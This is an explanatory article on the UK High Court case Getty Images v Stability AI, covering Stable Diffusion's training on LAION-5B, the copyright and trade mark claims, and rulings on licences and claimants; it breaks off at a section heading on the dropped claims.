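# Getty Images v Stability AI: the UK High Court ruling on AI training, copyright and trade marks

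## The companies, the image generator and the law involved

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English lawsuit over an AI image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the photographs used to train it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided it in the High Court in London on 4 November 2025. Her judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), dismissed what was left of Getty's copyright claim but held that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, because early versions of the generator had put Getty Images and iStock watermarks on pictures they generated. She called the trade mark findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", historic in the sense that they concern versions Stability has since replaced. Getty appealed on copyright, and its case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a preview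 of the hearing by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Both companies presented the result as a victory. Getty called the trade mark findings "a significant win for intellectual property owners" in a statement printed in *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025), by the technology lawyers' society SCL. Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, titled their account *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims*. Hersey (2025), in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*, reported that the court described Stability as the overall winner so far at a costs hearing in December 2025. By then each side had spent more than £7 million.

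Getty's case was originally much broader. It alleged that Stability scraped millions of its pictures from the web and copied them to train the model, and that some of the generated images reproduced its photographs. It dropped both claims shortly before closing speeches at the trial in June 2025, so the judge never had to decide whether training an AI model in the UK on other people's photographs without permission infringes copyright. She acknowledged that the balance between the creative and AI industries is of real importance to society, but said she could only rule on the "(diminished) case" still before her.

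### Getty Images and Stability AI

Getty's business dates from 1995 and grew through mergers and acquisitions, including the purchase of the Canadian company iStockphoto. It licenses photographs, video, illustrations and audio to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks, airlines and other customers in more than 200 countries. Its websites offer hundreds of millions of items. Some are editorial (news, sport, real people and events), and the rest are "creative content", the trade's term for stock pictures shot in advance for any customer to use.

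Getty does not own all the photographs and videos on its sites. It employs some photographers, hires others by the day for particular events, buys whole collections, and takes licences from outside contributors who keep their copyright. One of those contributors is the photographer Thomas Barwick, whose company is the sixth claimant and has about 35,000 photographs and 15,000 videos on Getty's sites. The other five claimants belong to the Getty group. Because some pictures were owned and others licensed, the parties later argued a good deal about who was entitled to sue.

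Anyone can browse the collection, but every picture on display has a watermark across it, a translucent grey banner with the Getty Images or iStock name and, on photographs, the photographer's name beneath. Customers must pay for a licence to get a copy without the watermark. Each picture also has a caption, which may be a few generic words or a long, detailed description. Getty argues that good photographs with good captions are highly desirable for machine learning, and the way an image generator works, described below, supports this.

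Getty also sells an image generator by subscription. It launched the tool in 2023 with the chip company NVIDIA, using only its licensed creative library as training material. This fits Getty's position in court, where it said it did not want to curtail AI as such. It complained that developers who take creative work without regard to the rights in it pose an existential threat to the industries that produce it.

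Since the trial, Getty has abandoned a planned $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock, a rival picture library. The UK competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cleared the merger in May 2026 on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business (CMA, *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*, 2026). Getty would not proceed on those terms. It gave notice of termination on 7 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Getty Images notified Shutterstock of termination of proposed merger agreement*, 2026). Its board also intended to bring in a financial adviser to look at other ways of financing the company, according to the picture-industry body CEPIC (*Getty Images and Shutterstock terminate planned $3.7 billion merger*, 2026).

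Stability AI, founded by Emad Mostaque, is a much younger business. It was incorporated in England and Wales on 4 November 2019, exactly six years before the judgment. According to Not Ltd's *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*, the company is based in London and the film-maker James Cameron is on its board. Stability AI develops models that generate images, music and text, and describes itself as open-source, meaning that it publishes much of its software for others to use and alter.

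The case concerns four families of Stable Diffusion: v1.x from August 2022, v2.x from November 2022, SD XL from 2023, and v1.6 from November 2023. For most of them, the public could download the model weights, the file of numbers that determines what the model produces, and run the generator on a home computer. Stability also offered access over the internet through a website called DreamStudio and a service for software developers. UK users of these services sent their requests to a model running on machines abroad. This difference matters because the copyright claim that remained at judgment was about importing and distributing the model, and only a downloaded model enters the UK.

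All versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of image addresses and captions that a German non-profit had compiled from the web. Stability accepted that at least some Getty pictures were used in training. It also admitted, for the purposes of the case, that one large English-language portion of the list contains about 12.3 million items from Getty's collection. The number actually used in training may differ because engineers filter such lists before each training run, and the judge declined to make a finding on it.

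### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights. They begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them gradually until the network performs its task well. To train an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture, like the snow on an old television screen, and the network has to estimate what noise they added.

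Before any of that happens, a separate program called an autoencoder shrinks the picture. One half of the autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the other half turns such a grid back into an image. Engineers call the compressed form "latent space", hence the name latent diffusion. The idea comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, most of whom were then at CompVis, a group at a Munich university. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and used much of their computation on detail that no viewer would notice. Training the most powerful of them could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Rombach and colleagues removed that detail first and trained the diffusion model on what remained.

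According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which CompVis published with the first version of the model, the encoder reduces each side of the image by a factor of eight. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. The encoder compresses it to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, or 16,384 in all, one forty-eighth of the original.

One step of training then goes like this. The software takes a compressed picture, adds a random amount of noise to it, and feeds the result to the network together with the picture's caption, which a text encoder has turned into numbers. The network produces its estimate of the noise. The software compares the estimate with the noise it really added and computes the error:

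‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the true noise and ε̂ is the network's estimate. The estimate depends on the noisy compressed picture zₜ, on a number t that marks how far the noising has gone, and on the encoded caption y. The double bars and the square mean that the software squares each difference between ε and ε̂ and adds up the results. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. As engineers repeat this with new pictures and new noise, the average error falls.

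No single photograph has much influence on the trained model. The software processes pictures in batches (2,048 at a time for the first version of Stable Diffusion) and adjusts the weights to suit the batch as a whole. One picture may push a weight up while others push it down. According to the technical primer that both sides agreed for the trial, training makes most progress where many pictures share a pattern, because they push the same weights the same way. Captions let the network associate such patterns with words. A grey banner across many photographs is also a shared pattern, which helps to explain how a program with no concept of Getty Images as a company could generate pictures bearing Getty's watermark.

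The software makes a picture, in a process called inference, by running the same network on a grid of pure random noise, with no original image to recover. The user types a prompt, such as "an astronaut riding a horse", and the network uses those words to estimate which part of the grid is noise. The software removes some of that noise and repeats the process over a series of steps. The prompt steers each estimate because the network's weights reflect millions of pairings of pictures with captions. The decoder half of the autoencoder then expands the small grid into a full-sized picture. Repeating a prompt gives a different picture unless the user fixes the starting noise, which makes the result practically the same. Users can also start with their own image and add noise to it.

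The High Court recorded that inference does not use the training photographs and that the model does not store them, but that they indirectly control much of what the model does. Stability based its defence to the copyright claim on the fact that the model stores no pictures. Getty accepted that fact and relied on the making of the weights, which required copying its photographs and repeatedly exposing the network to them. Models of this type can occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, which engineers call memorisation, but the judge had no evidence that this had happened with any of the Getty works in the case.

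### The rights Getty relied on

Copyright gives the owner of an original work, such as a photograph or a film, the right to stop others from copying it. This right is national, so the same photograph has a UK copyright, a US copyright, a German copyright and so on, and each covers what people do in that country. Copying a photograph onto a computer in the United States does not infringe its UK copyright, though the owner may well have a claim in an American court. Getty's training claim did not succeed in London because Getty had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the UK. Pinsent Masons noted in its report on the ruling that owners remain free to sue in the countries where the copying took place. Getty is pursuing Stability separately in the United States.

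English law also separates primary from secondary infringement. Primary infringement means doing something in the UK that the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying. Secondary infringement covers what Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* calls "downstream dealings" with infringing goods, for instance by a trader who imports pirated discs from a factory abroad. Because the trader copied nothing, he is liable only if he knew, or had reason to believe, that the discs were infringing copies.

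With its primary claims gone, Getty was left to argue that Stable Diffusion was like a pirated disc, and that Stability had imported it into the UK and distributed it there. Getty said the model counts as an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The comparison is awkward because a pirated disc contains the film, and Getty did not say that the model contained its photographs. The main legal question at trial was whether the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the UK copyright statute, allows Getty's reading of "infringing copy", and Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal.

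Database right, a separate and less familiar protection, belongs to whoever invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. It lets them object when someone extracts a substantial part of those contents, even if they hold no copyright in the individual items. Getty's searchable collection, with its captions, keywords and dates, is the kind of database the right is meant to protect. But Getty's database claim depended on the same acts as its training and output claims, and Getty dropped it along with them.

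A registered trade mark protects a sign that identifies a business's goods or services to customers. The owner registers the sign for particular kinds of goods and services and can then object when another business uses the same or a similar sign in trade, subject to conditions in the Trade Marks Act 1994. Getty relied on three UK registrations for GETTY IMAGES, one of them for its logo, and two for ISTOCK. Stability did not dispute that the marks were distinctive and well known.

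Getty's trade mark complaint was that people in the UK, using Stable Diffusion in the normal way, would sometimes receive pictures with Getty's marks on them. This claim did not depend on where the training had taken place or whether a generated picture resembled any real photograph, so it could survive the loss of the training claim. But it offered Getty much less, since a developer can comply by keeping watermarks out of the pictures and still use a model trained on Getty's photographs.

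Passing off is a judge-made claim that is older than trade mark law and needs no registration. Under the usual test, set out by Lord Diplock in a 1979 House of Lords case, a trader commits it by making a misrepresentation to customers in the course of trade, where harm to another trader's business or goodwill is foreseeable and the harm occurs or probably will. Goodwill here is roughly a name's power to attract customers. Getty argued that a watermark on a synthetic picture misrepresents the picture's origin, and by closing speeches it accepted that the point would "stand or fall" with its trade mark claim. The judge could not see that passing off added anything to her existing trade mark findings, and she declined to decide it.

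## 2021 to 2022: how Stable Diffusion was trained and released

Stable Diffusion began as university research by CompVis, Professor Björn Ommer's computer vision group, which moved from Heidelberg to Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. On 20 December 2021 Rombach and colleagues, including Patrick Esser of the AI company Runway, published their latent diffusion paper. A day later CompVis put the code and trained weights for its model on the code-sharing site GitHub. CompVis released an updated model in April 2022. Both sides agreed that Stability had no responsibility for that model, but Stability's technical expert told the High Court that the paper and the GitHub code supplied the underlying architecture of the first Stable Diffusion.

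Stability's main contribution was computing power. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, agreed to let Robin Rombach and another CompVis researcher connect over the internet to a cluster of machines that Amazon Web Services provided to Stability. Stability described this as support for academic and non-profit research, and said there was no sign that it got anything in return except goodwill. In an LMU press release, Ommer said the extra computing power and training examples had made the group's model one of the most powerful of its kind.

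According to the model card from CompVis, training the first version took 150,000 hours of processor time on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, in an Amazon cloud region in the eastern United States. With all 256 chips running in parallel, that would take about 24 days. This is consistent with Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which dates the training to "the last month" and gives the size of the whole cluster as 4,000 chips. The judge made no finding on where the training took place, because Getty had dropped its training claim.

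### The LAION-5B list

LAION, the Hamburg non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, had earlier published a smaller list of about 400 million pictures, which CompVis used to train its own latent diffusion model.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the list from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the pages' code for images with "alt text", the description that a screen reader speaks aloud for a blind user. Their software then downloaded each image to check it, and discarded items with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and suspicious files.

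The main filter tested whether the text matched the picture. It used CLIP, an OpenAI program that turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, in such a way that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The software measured the similarity as

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u is the list for the picture, v is the list for the text, and θ is the angle between them if one treats each list as an arrow in space. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. LAION dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. That removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English text. The English portion is called LAION-2B-en.

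Getty's websites suited this procedure. Each picture has its own page, with an address for the image file and an alt text tag that contains the caption. The images on these pages carry watermarks, so a program that collects the images also collects the watermarks.

LAION published a table of web addresses and captions without the pictures. The table also gave each picture's dimensions, its similarity score, and estimates of how likely it was to contain a watermark or adult content. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the list had to download the pictures from the original websites, a step engineers call materialisation. According to Stability, the training software downloaded each picture and stored a copy on Amazon's storage service, then later retrieved it and made a temporary copy in the memory of the graphics processors used for training. Getty's original training claim was about these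 copies.

Schuhmann and colleagues did not consider the list ready for commercial products. They strongly recommended it for academic research only, and advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying how the resulting models behaved. In the same paper, they thanked Stability for "continuous financial support" and for hosting. Stability admitted in the lawsuit that it had let LAION use the Amazon cluster at about the time the list came out, on 31 March 2022. Katherine Crowson, who co-wrote the paper, appears in Stability's August 2022 announcement as the company's lead developer for generative AI.

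### How many pictures came from Getty

The judgment includes two figures of about 12 million, but neither is a count of the Getty pictures used in training. Getty's letter of claim, dated 16 January 2023, alleged that 12 million links to its content had been scraped and used to train AI models. Stability later admitted to 12.3 million items, which are the Getty entries in LAION-2B-en, about one in every 190 entries in that dataset. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a search engine for 12,096,835 of the training images, but these came from websites of all kinds, and the figure is unrelated to Getty's count.

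The network did not necessarily process every picture on the list. CompVis lists 237,000 training steps on LAION-2B-en for the first version. At 2,048 pictures a step, that is about 485 million pictures, or a fifth of the English list. CompVis then switched to a selection of 170 million high-resolution images, which the network went through a little over twice on average. For v1.2 it used pictures that a program had rated as attractive and more likely than not to be free of watermarks. Some of Getty's 12.3 million items may therefore never have been used in training, while others were used several times. The number of pictures downloaded could also differ from the number used in training, since an engineer can store a picture and never train on it.

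Getty still wanted the High Court to make a finding on the number, for three reasons, all of which the judge rejected. First, Getty argued that Stability's admissions about particular works did not cover v1.1 to v1.3. The parties had tried the copyright claim on sample works, however, so the judge did not need a total. Second, Getty argued that the frequency of watermarks in the training pictures affects how often a model generates them. But it had no evidence linking the number of watermarked training pictures to the number of watermarked outputs, and had not argued its case on probabilities. Third, Getty argued that the scale of any infringement would affect additional damages, which a court can award for flagrant conduct. That point did not need to be decided because the judge dismissed the copyright claim.

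She also doubted that she could have reached a reliable number. Getty does not necessarily own or exclusively license the copyright in every picture on its site, and checking the rights in millions of pictures was "plainly impractical". She could give little weight to a Getty witness statement on the numbers because of how it had been produced. In closing, Getty asked her to find only that each version it listed had involved not "substantially fewer than millions" of its pictures and copyright works, but she thought this too vague to be useful. Stability had conceded before trial that training used "many" of the copyright works, but nobody has established how many.

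### The releases

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public on 22 August. The second announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described the model as a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Users downloaded the code from GitHub and the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Experts could then alter the code or train the model further on their own pictures.

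The model spread quickly. The High Court cited an October 2022 press report of more than 200,000 downloads and 1.5 million DreamStudio users. An unofficial v1.5 came out that month, but Getty dropped that version from its case.

| Version | Release | Who published the weights | How users got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4 | 22 August 2022 | CompVis | Download from CompVis pages; Stability's service for developers; DreamStudio (v1.4 only) |
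| v2.0 and v2.1 | 24 November and 7 December 2022 | Stability | Download from Stability's pages; service for developers; DreamStudio |
| SD XL | Beta in April 2023; further versions in June, July and November 2023 | Stability, except for the beta, which it did not offer for download | Beta through DreamStudio and the service for developers; later versions also by download |
| v1.6 | About November 2023 | Nobody | Stability's service for developers |

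Stability took over the work between the first two rows. Rombach joined the company in autumn 2022 as head of research, though he stayed in Germany. His team trained v2.0 from scratch with a different text encoder. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company's DeepFloyd team selected the training pictures from LAION-5B. They filtered out adult content so strictly that few pictures of people remained, and users found people harder to generate. Two weeks later the company loosened the filter and trained the model further to produce v2.1, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022).

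SD XL's main network has 2.6 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 860 million in v1.4, according to Podell, English and colleagues (2023) in *SDXL*. Stability AI at first restricted the weights of version 0.9 to researchers. It released version 1.0 on 26 July 2023, and Amazon also offered it to its cloud customers, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023).

Stability published less about its training pictures over time. Podell and colleagues, who worked at the company, wrote only that they had used "an internal dataset", and the SD XL model cards omit the training data. At trial, both sides agreed that every version used parts of LAION-5B. This is compatible with the paper, since an internal dataset can be a selection from a public list, but outsiders could not have learned from the paper that SD XL used LAION-5B.

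Despite its number, v1.6 came after the first SD XL releases and used their architecture. The judge recorded that Stability had not published v1.6's weights and that the model did not appear to be available for download. Later in the judgment she included v1.6 among the versions Stability had distributed through Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement. The discrepancy did not affect the outcome, because the copyright claim failed for other reasons.

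### Who was responsible for v1.x

Before she reached Getty's main claims, the judge had to decide who had released v1.x on the CompVis pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, the only places to download it. Getty said that Stability imported the model into the UK when people there downloaded it. Getty accepted that its copyright claim over v1.x would fail if Stability had not made the model available on those pages.

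Getty argued that Stability had talked about Stable Diffusion the way a company talks about its own product. It relied on Stability's admission that it had "launched" the model in August 2022, and on emails and chat messages from that summer. Mostaque wrote to a potential investor about "our cutting edge open image model". He told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now", and in July he told colleagues that the model would be released on both the CompVis and the Stability GitHub pages.

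The High Court took this as the language of collaborators. In a chat on 8 August, Christoph Schuhmann of LAION had called the launch a "cooperative" effort by Stability, LAION, CompVis and the research group EleutherAI, and nobody disagreed. In the same chat, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, worried that the academic model and Stability's commercial service had the same name. He said that if someone made horrible pictures with the unrestricted model, people might blame the service, which had safeguards. He suggested a different name for the academic release, and the judge inferred that he saw the model as a CompVis product.

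The published record also pointed to CompVis. Stability's announcements linked to CompVis pages for the weights and code, and the Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had mentioned did not yet exist. The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as copyright owners. On its GitHub page, CompVis thanked Stability as a sponsor, for a "generous compute donation". When v2.0 came out three months later, Stability directed users to "our GitHub" and the licence named Stability. The judge held that by linking to the CompVis pages in August, Stability had only told people where to find the model.

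Some of Stability's public statements suggest a larger role. In the 22 August announcement, Stability AI said it had developed a safety filter that came with the software by default. Stability AI (2023) told the US Congress that it had "collaborated with research partners to release" the model. But these statements also fit a joint project in which CompVis published the model, and Getty had to prove that Stability itself had made it available on those pages.

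Getty might have had an easier task if it had argued joint liability. Under English law, a person who procures someone else's infringement, or joins in a common plan to commit it, can be liable together with the infringer. But Getty had expressly given up any such case, as recorded in a court order of 28 March 2025. That left direct liability, which required Stability to have done the infringing act itself. The judge, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, said that funding the development of v1.x, or even commissioning or procuring the relevant acts, would not be enough.

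Getty also asked the judge to draw an inference against Stability because it had not called a Mr Vencu as a witness. He had provided computing and storage for research teams at Stability since February 2022 and had taken part in some of the chats. The judge agreed that he would probably have had relevant evidence. She would have considered drawing the inference if Getty had first made out a case on the documents, but she thought they supported the opposite conclusion.

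Stability offered v1.x through its developer service and v1.4 through DreamStudio. Neither service involved downloading the model, so Getty could pursue v1.x over watermarks on the generated pictures but not over importing the model. Getty's copyright claim therefore depended on the later versions, which Stability accepted responsibility for releasing.

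## January 2023 to May 2025: the claims and who was entitled to bring them

Getty started the English case on 16 January 2023, less than five months after the public release of Stable Diffusion, and served its detailed claim on 12 May. It alleged six kinds of wrongdoing, and Stability disputed all of them.

| Claim | What Getty alleged | Stability's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: training | Stability copied Getty's pictures onto computers in the UK while developing and training the model | The training took place abroad |
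| Copyright: outputs | Some generated images reproduced a substantial part of Getty's photographs | They did not reproduce a substantial part |
| Copyright: secondary infringement | Stability imported an infringing copy, the model itself, and dealt in it | The law covers only physical articles |
| Database right | Stability extracted and reused a substantial part of Getty's database | Getty had not invested enough in it, and its owner did not qualify for the right |
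| Trade marks | Generated images carried Getty Images and iStock watermarks | Stability did not use the marks in trade, and watermarks appeared only if someone contrived to produce them |
| Passing off | The watermarks misrepresented where the images came from | As for trade marks |

On copyright, Getty asked for a declaration that Stability had infringed, an injunction against further infringement, and either damages or Stability's profits from the infringement. The law firm CMS's summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, lists an injunction and damages or profits as the main remedies sought in the case as a whole. Getty wanted the injunction to cover Stable Diffusion. Reuters' *Getty asks London court to stop UK sales of Stability AI system* (2023) described this as a request to keep the product off the British market.

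According to CMS, Getty alleged that 7.3 million of the 12 million items used to train the first version were copyright works that it owned or licensed, as were 4.4 million of the 7.5 million used for the second.

### Stability's attempt to end two claims early

Before filing a defence, Stability asked the court in July 2023 to throw out the training and secondary infringement claims without a trial. English judges can do this when a claim has no real prospect of success. To survive, a claim needs only a "realistic" chance rather than a "fanciful" one. The judge must also allow for evidence that may emerge later, such as the other side's internal documents.

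Getty had little direct evidence on training. Only one paragraph of its claim connected the training with the UK. In it, Getty inferred that some of the pictures had probably reached computers in the UK, because many of Stability's developers lived and worked there. Stability replied that it had trained the model only in Amazon data centres in the United States. Mostaque said he was confident that no employee based in the UK had ever worked on the model. His staff had asked the employees or their managers, but he did not tell the court what they had answered.

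Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused Stability's application on 1 December 2023. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2023), she pointed out several gaps in Mostaque's account. He had said in an interview posted in August 2022 that "the LAION guys were obviously here a while ago" and that some of them worked for Stability. He had also talked about getting programmers out of Russia and Ukraine and fast-tracking their UK residency. Amazon's billing records showed small charges for data transfers involving its London region, which Stability could not yet explain. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, said these transfers could have included a large number of images.

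None of this proved that anyone had trained the model in the UK. The judge said that some of Stability's evidence would, on its face, strongly support a finding that no one had. She added, "This is not, however, the trial of this action" (quoted in The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images' IP dispute with Stability AI to go to trial*). She wanted a fuller investigation of the London transfers, the computers Stability had used before it moved to Amazon, and the work of its UK development team. She also wanted to know where the LAION staff and the Russian and Ukrainian programmers had worked. Getty dropped the claim before she could rule on these points.

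The dispute over secondary infringement was a legal one, about the 1988 copyright statute's requirement that an infringing copy be an "article". Stability argued that an article must be a physical object, which would exclude software that people download. Smith found that earlier cases did not settle the point. One was about a memory chip, which is plainly physical. In another, a claimant without a lawyer had sued Google, and the court had heard no detailed argument on the question. At the hearing, Getty's barrister raised a new argument, based on later amendments to the statute, that an infringing copy can be electronic. Stability's barrister could not respond to it fully, so Smith left the meaning of "article" for the trial.

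The judge also considered a late addition to the outputs claim, about the feature that lets users start from an image they supply. In the downloaded software, a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise the program adds to that image. Near 0, it adds very little, and the result closely resembles the original. Getty said a user could copy one of its photographs this way, and the judge thought the point arguable.

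### More than 50,000 possible claimants

An exclusive licensee can sue for copyright infringement in the UK as if it owned the copyright. The owner can also sue, so the licensee must either make the owner a party or get the court's permission to proceed without them. Otherwise a defendant could lose to the licensee and then face a second claim from the owner over the same picture. Getty estimated that more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors owned the copyright in material they had licensed to it exclusively.

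Getty tried to deal with this through a representative claim, in which one person sues for everyone who has "the same interest" and the result binds them all. Thomas Barwick's company was to represent the other contributors. Stability formally objected in June 2024 and later said the claim would leave the court with "an untriable mess".

Smith (2025) rejected the representative claim on 14 January 2025, mainly because nobody could say who belonged to the group. Getty had first defined the group as the exclusive licensors whose copyright Stability had infringed, so the court would have had to decide the case before it could identify them. If Getty lost, the group would have no members and the judgment would bind nobody.

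Getty then relied instead on whether Stability had used a contributor's work in training. This was at least a question of fact, but nobody had a list of the pictures used, and Getty's witness said compiling one would be "practically impossible without significant resources". Getty objected that Stability was the one with the information. The objection has some force, since a developer that discloses little about its training data makes it harder for photographers to sue as a group.

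On the last day of the hearing, Getty proposed a simpler group, made up of everyone who had signed one of six versions of its standard contract. The judge thought this would identify people clearly and wrote that she had "wavered". But Getty had given Stability no notice of the proposal, the trial was due in June, and neither side had a workable plan for trying so many contributors' claims.

Getty had warned that a refusal would mean the English courts could not handle infringement on this scale. The judge disagreed and suggested that she could instead let Getty sue without the contributors if Getty protected Stability from later claims by them. Getty said that its contracts already gave it control over such claims. But Stability was not a party to those contracts and could not enforce them, and some of them had no clause giving Getty that control. The judge remarked that if the clauses were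 as clear as Getty said, it was hard to see what Getty would lose by promising to cover Stability against those claims.

Getty had refused to give that promise but changed its mind after the ruling. According to Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* (2025), it undertook to indemnify Stability against damages and reasonable legal costs from later claims by these contributors, and to take reasonable steps to enforce its control over their claims. The court then allowed Getty to proceed without them.

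### The samples

The parties used two sets of sample works. One contained 11 works: four that Getty said it owned, and four photographs and three films by Barwick. The other contained 17 works that Getty had chosen for its outputs claim. Stability agreed not to dispute that these 17 were among the training images for v1.4, v2.0 and SD XL.

The parties also sorted the licence agreements into 14 groups and chose one agreement from each. The judge had hoped that the trial could avoid examining the licences, which Stability's barrister had called a "Pandora's box". But Stability disputed that the licences were exclusive, and if they were not, Getty could not sue over the pictures they covered. By the start of the trial, the case's list of issues had grown to 57.

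The judge dismissed the remaining copyright claim because she found that the model was not an infringing copy, so her findings on these samples did not affect the result. She made those findings in case a higher court disagreed with her about the model.

### The cricket ground photographs

Getty dropped four of the 17 works, and Stability accepted the claimed ownership of eight. That left five, all of which Getty said it owned because one of its companies had employed the photographer. Under the 1988 Act, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees create in the course of their work, unless they have agreed otherwise.

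Two of the five show storm clouds at sunset over the Gabba cricket ground in Australia. Mark Kolbe took them on 7 November 2015. Getty said he worked at the time for Getty Images Sales Australia, and that the copyright had passed from that company, through another Getty company, to Getty Images (US), the main claimant. But his only employment contract, from 2002, was with a different company, Getty Images Pty Limited.

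Getty's personnel system recorded that Getty Images Sales Australia had employed Kolbe continuously since November 1998, but the High Court pointed out that the company did not exist until June 2006. Getty had no document showing when, or whether, he had changed employer, and Kolbe did not give evidence. The judge found that Getty had not proved its title to either photograph. Kolbe may well have worked for some Getty company throughout, but Getty had to show which one employed him when he took the photographs and how the copyright had passed from that company to a claimant.

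Getty proved its title to the other three works, though its paperwork for one of them was also poor. The photographer, Rick Diamond, had signed a confidentiality agreement with Getty's American parent company, but Getty produced no employment contract between him and Getty Images (US). The judge accepted the testimony of Heather Cameron, who had worked at Getty for 26 years, that Getty Images (US) employed the photographers in its Los Angeles office: "That is who sent them their pay cheque." A witness with direct knowledge can therefore make up for a missing contract, but Cameron could say only that it was "possible" that Kolbe's employer had changed.

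The last two works were portraits by Andreas Rentz, a staff photographer in Germany. Stability argued that his contract only licensed his pictures to his employer. It had not put forward any German law, so the judge presumed that German law was the same as English law and held that the employer owned the portraits.

### Which licences were exclusive

Section 92 of the 1988 Act defines an exclusive licence as a written, signed licence that authorises the licensee and excludes everyone else, including the copyright owner. English courts have also held that the licensee must be a single person or company, so a licence to several companies is not exclusive, even if they belong to the same group. American law lets several licensees share exclusive rights.

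Because of this difference, most of Getty's sample licences did not count as exclusive under English law. New York law governed its standard contributor contracts, and the version from February 2007 defined "Getty Images" as the American company together with every company in its group. Getty argued that the opening words of the contract named only one company and that the later definition was circular. The judge rejected this reading because it would leave the words about the other companies with no meaning, a result courts should avoid under New York law. The photographer could not license the pictures to anyone outside the Getty group, so the licence was exclusive in the ordinary sense, but it did not meet the English definition.

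Seven later contracts, from 2007 to 2011, included the other companies only "where the context implies" or "infers" it. Getty argued that the clause granting the licence meant the American company alone, relying on evidence that this company then sublicensed the pictures to the others. The judge saw no reason to think contributors knew about Getty's internal arrangements. She read the contracts as granting rights to the whole group, so these licences failed too. She left one of the seven, licence #8, out of her formal lists, but she used it as her main example and rejected Getty's reading of it.

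Two contracts covering 2014 to 2018 did count as exclusive because Getty had added a sentence allowing "Getty Images" to sublicense its rights to its affiliates. That sentence would be pointless if the affiliates already had those rights.

Three iStock contracts in the sample also passed. Their contributors promised not to license their own exclusive content "except occasionally and then only for legitimate creative purposes". Stability said this exception let contributors compete with Getty. The judge thought it referred to the limited rights contributors kept under another clause, such as showing their work on a personal website or selling prints. If it didn't, she considered it too vague to enforce.

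Eight of the 14 sample licences failed and five passed. The judge's final lists omit the other, a 2006 iStock contract where the dispute was about signatures. Photographers under the failed licences still own their copyright, and the judge noted that Getty could sue in their names. But Getty would need the photographers as claimants, and it had already said that adding all of them would be practically impossible.

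The count may overstate the damage to Getty, because each new contract also covers the pictures a contributor supplied earlier. A photographer who joined in 2008 and later signed the 2014 terms would have brought the older work under an exclusive licence. Getty would have to prove that the photographer had signed.

### Signing by clicking

By the trial, both sides agreed that typing "I agree" or clicking an "I Accept" button counts as signing a licence. A signature mainly shows that a person intends to adopt a document, and a click can do that. The two sides still disagreed about whether particular iStock contributors had signed this way. As far as the judge knew, Getty had disclosed no record of who had typed the words.

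For two of the sample photographs, Getty relied on letters that the photographers wrote in March 2025. Devon Stephens recalled joining iStock in 2006 and wrote that "terms would have been accepted through the website". Nikolay Pandev remembered agreeing to exclusive terms online in about 2016. The High Court accepted on this evidence that both had signed their original contracts.

Getty also said that both men had moved to a new contract in 2017. Tanja Malnar, an iStock manager, said under cross-examination that contributors could postpone or ignore the new form. After a certain date, the company treated those who had done so as having accepted it and let them keep uploading. Getty conceded that a contributor who had only been treated as accepting had not signed. It said it was overwhelmingly likely that people had eventually typed "I agree", but it had no figures to support this, and neither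 photographer's letter mentioned the new terms.

The judge therefore would not find that either man had signed in 2017. She also refused to apply her findings about individual signatures to other contributors in the same group. She could use the sample to decide what a standard contract meant, but whether a particular photographer had signed it had to be decided separately for each licence.

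## June 2025: the claims Getty dropped and the limits of UK copyright abroad

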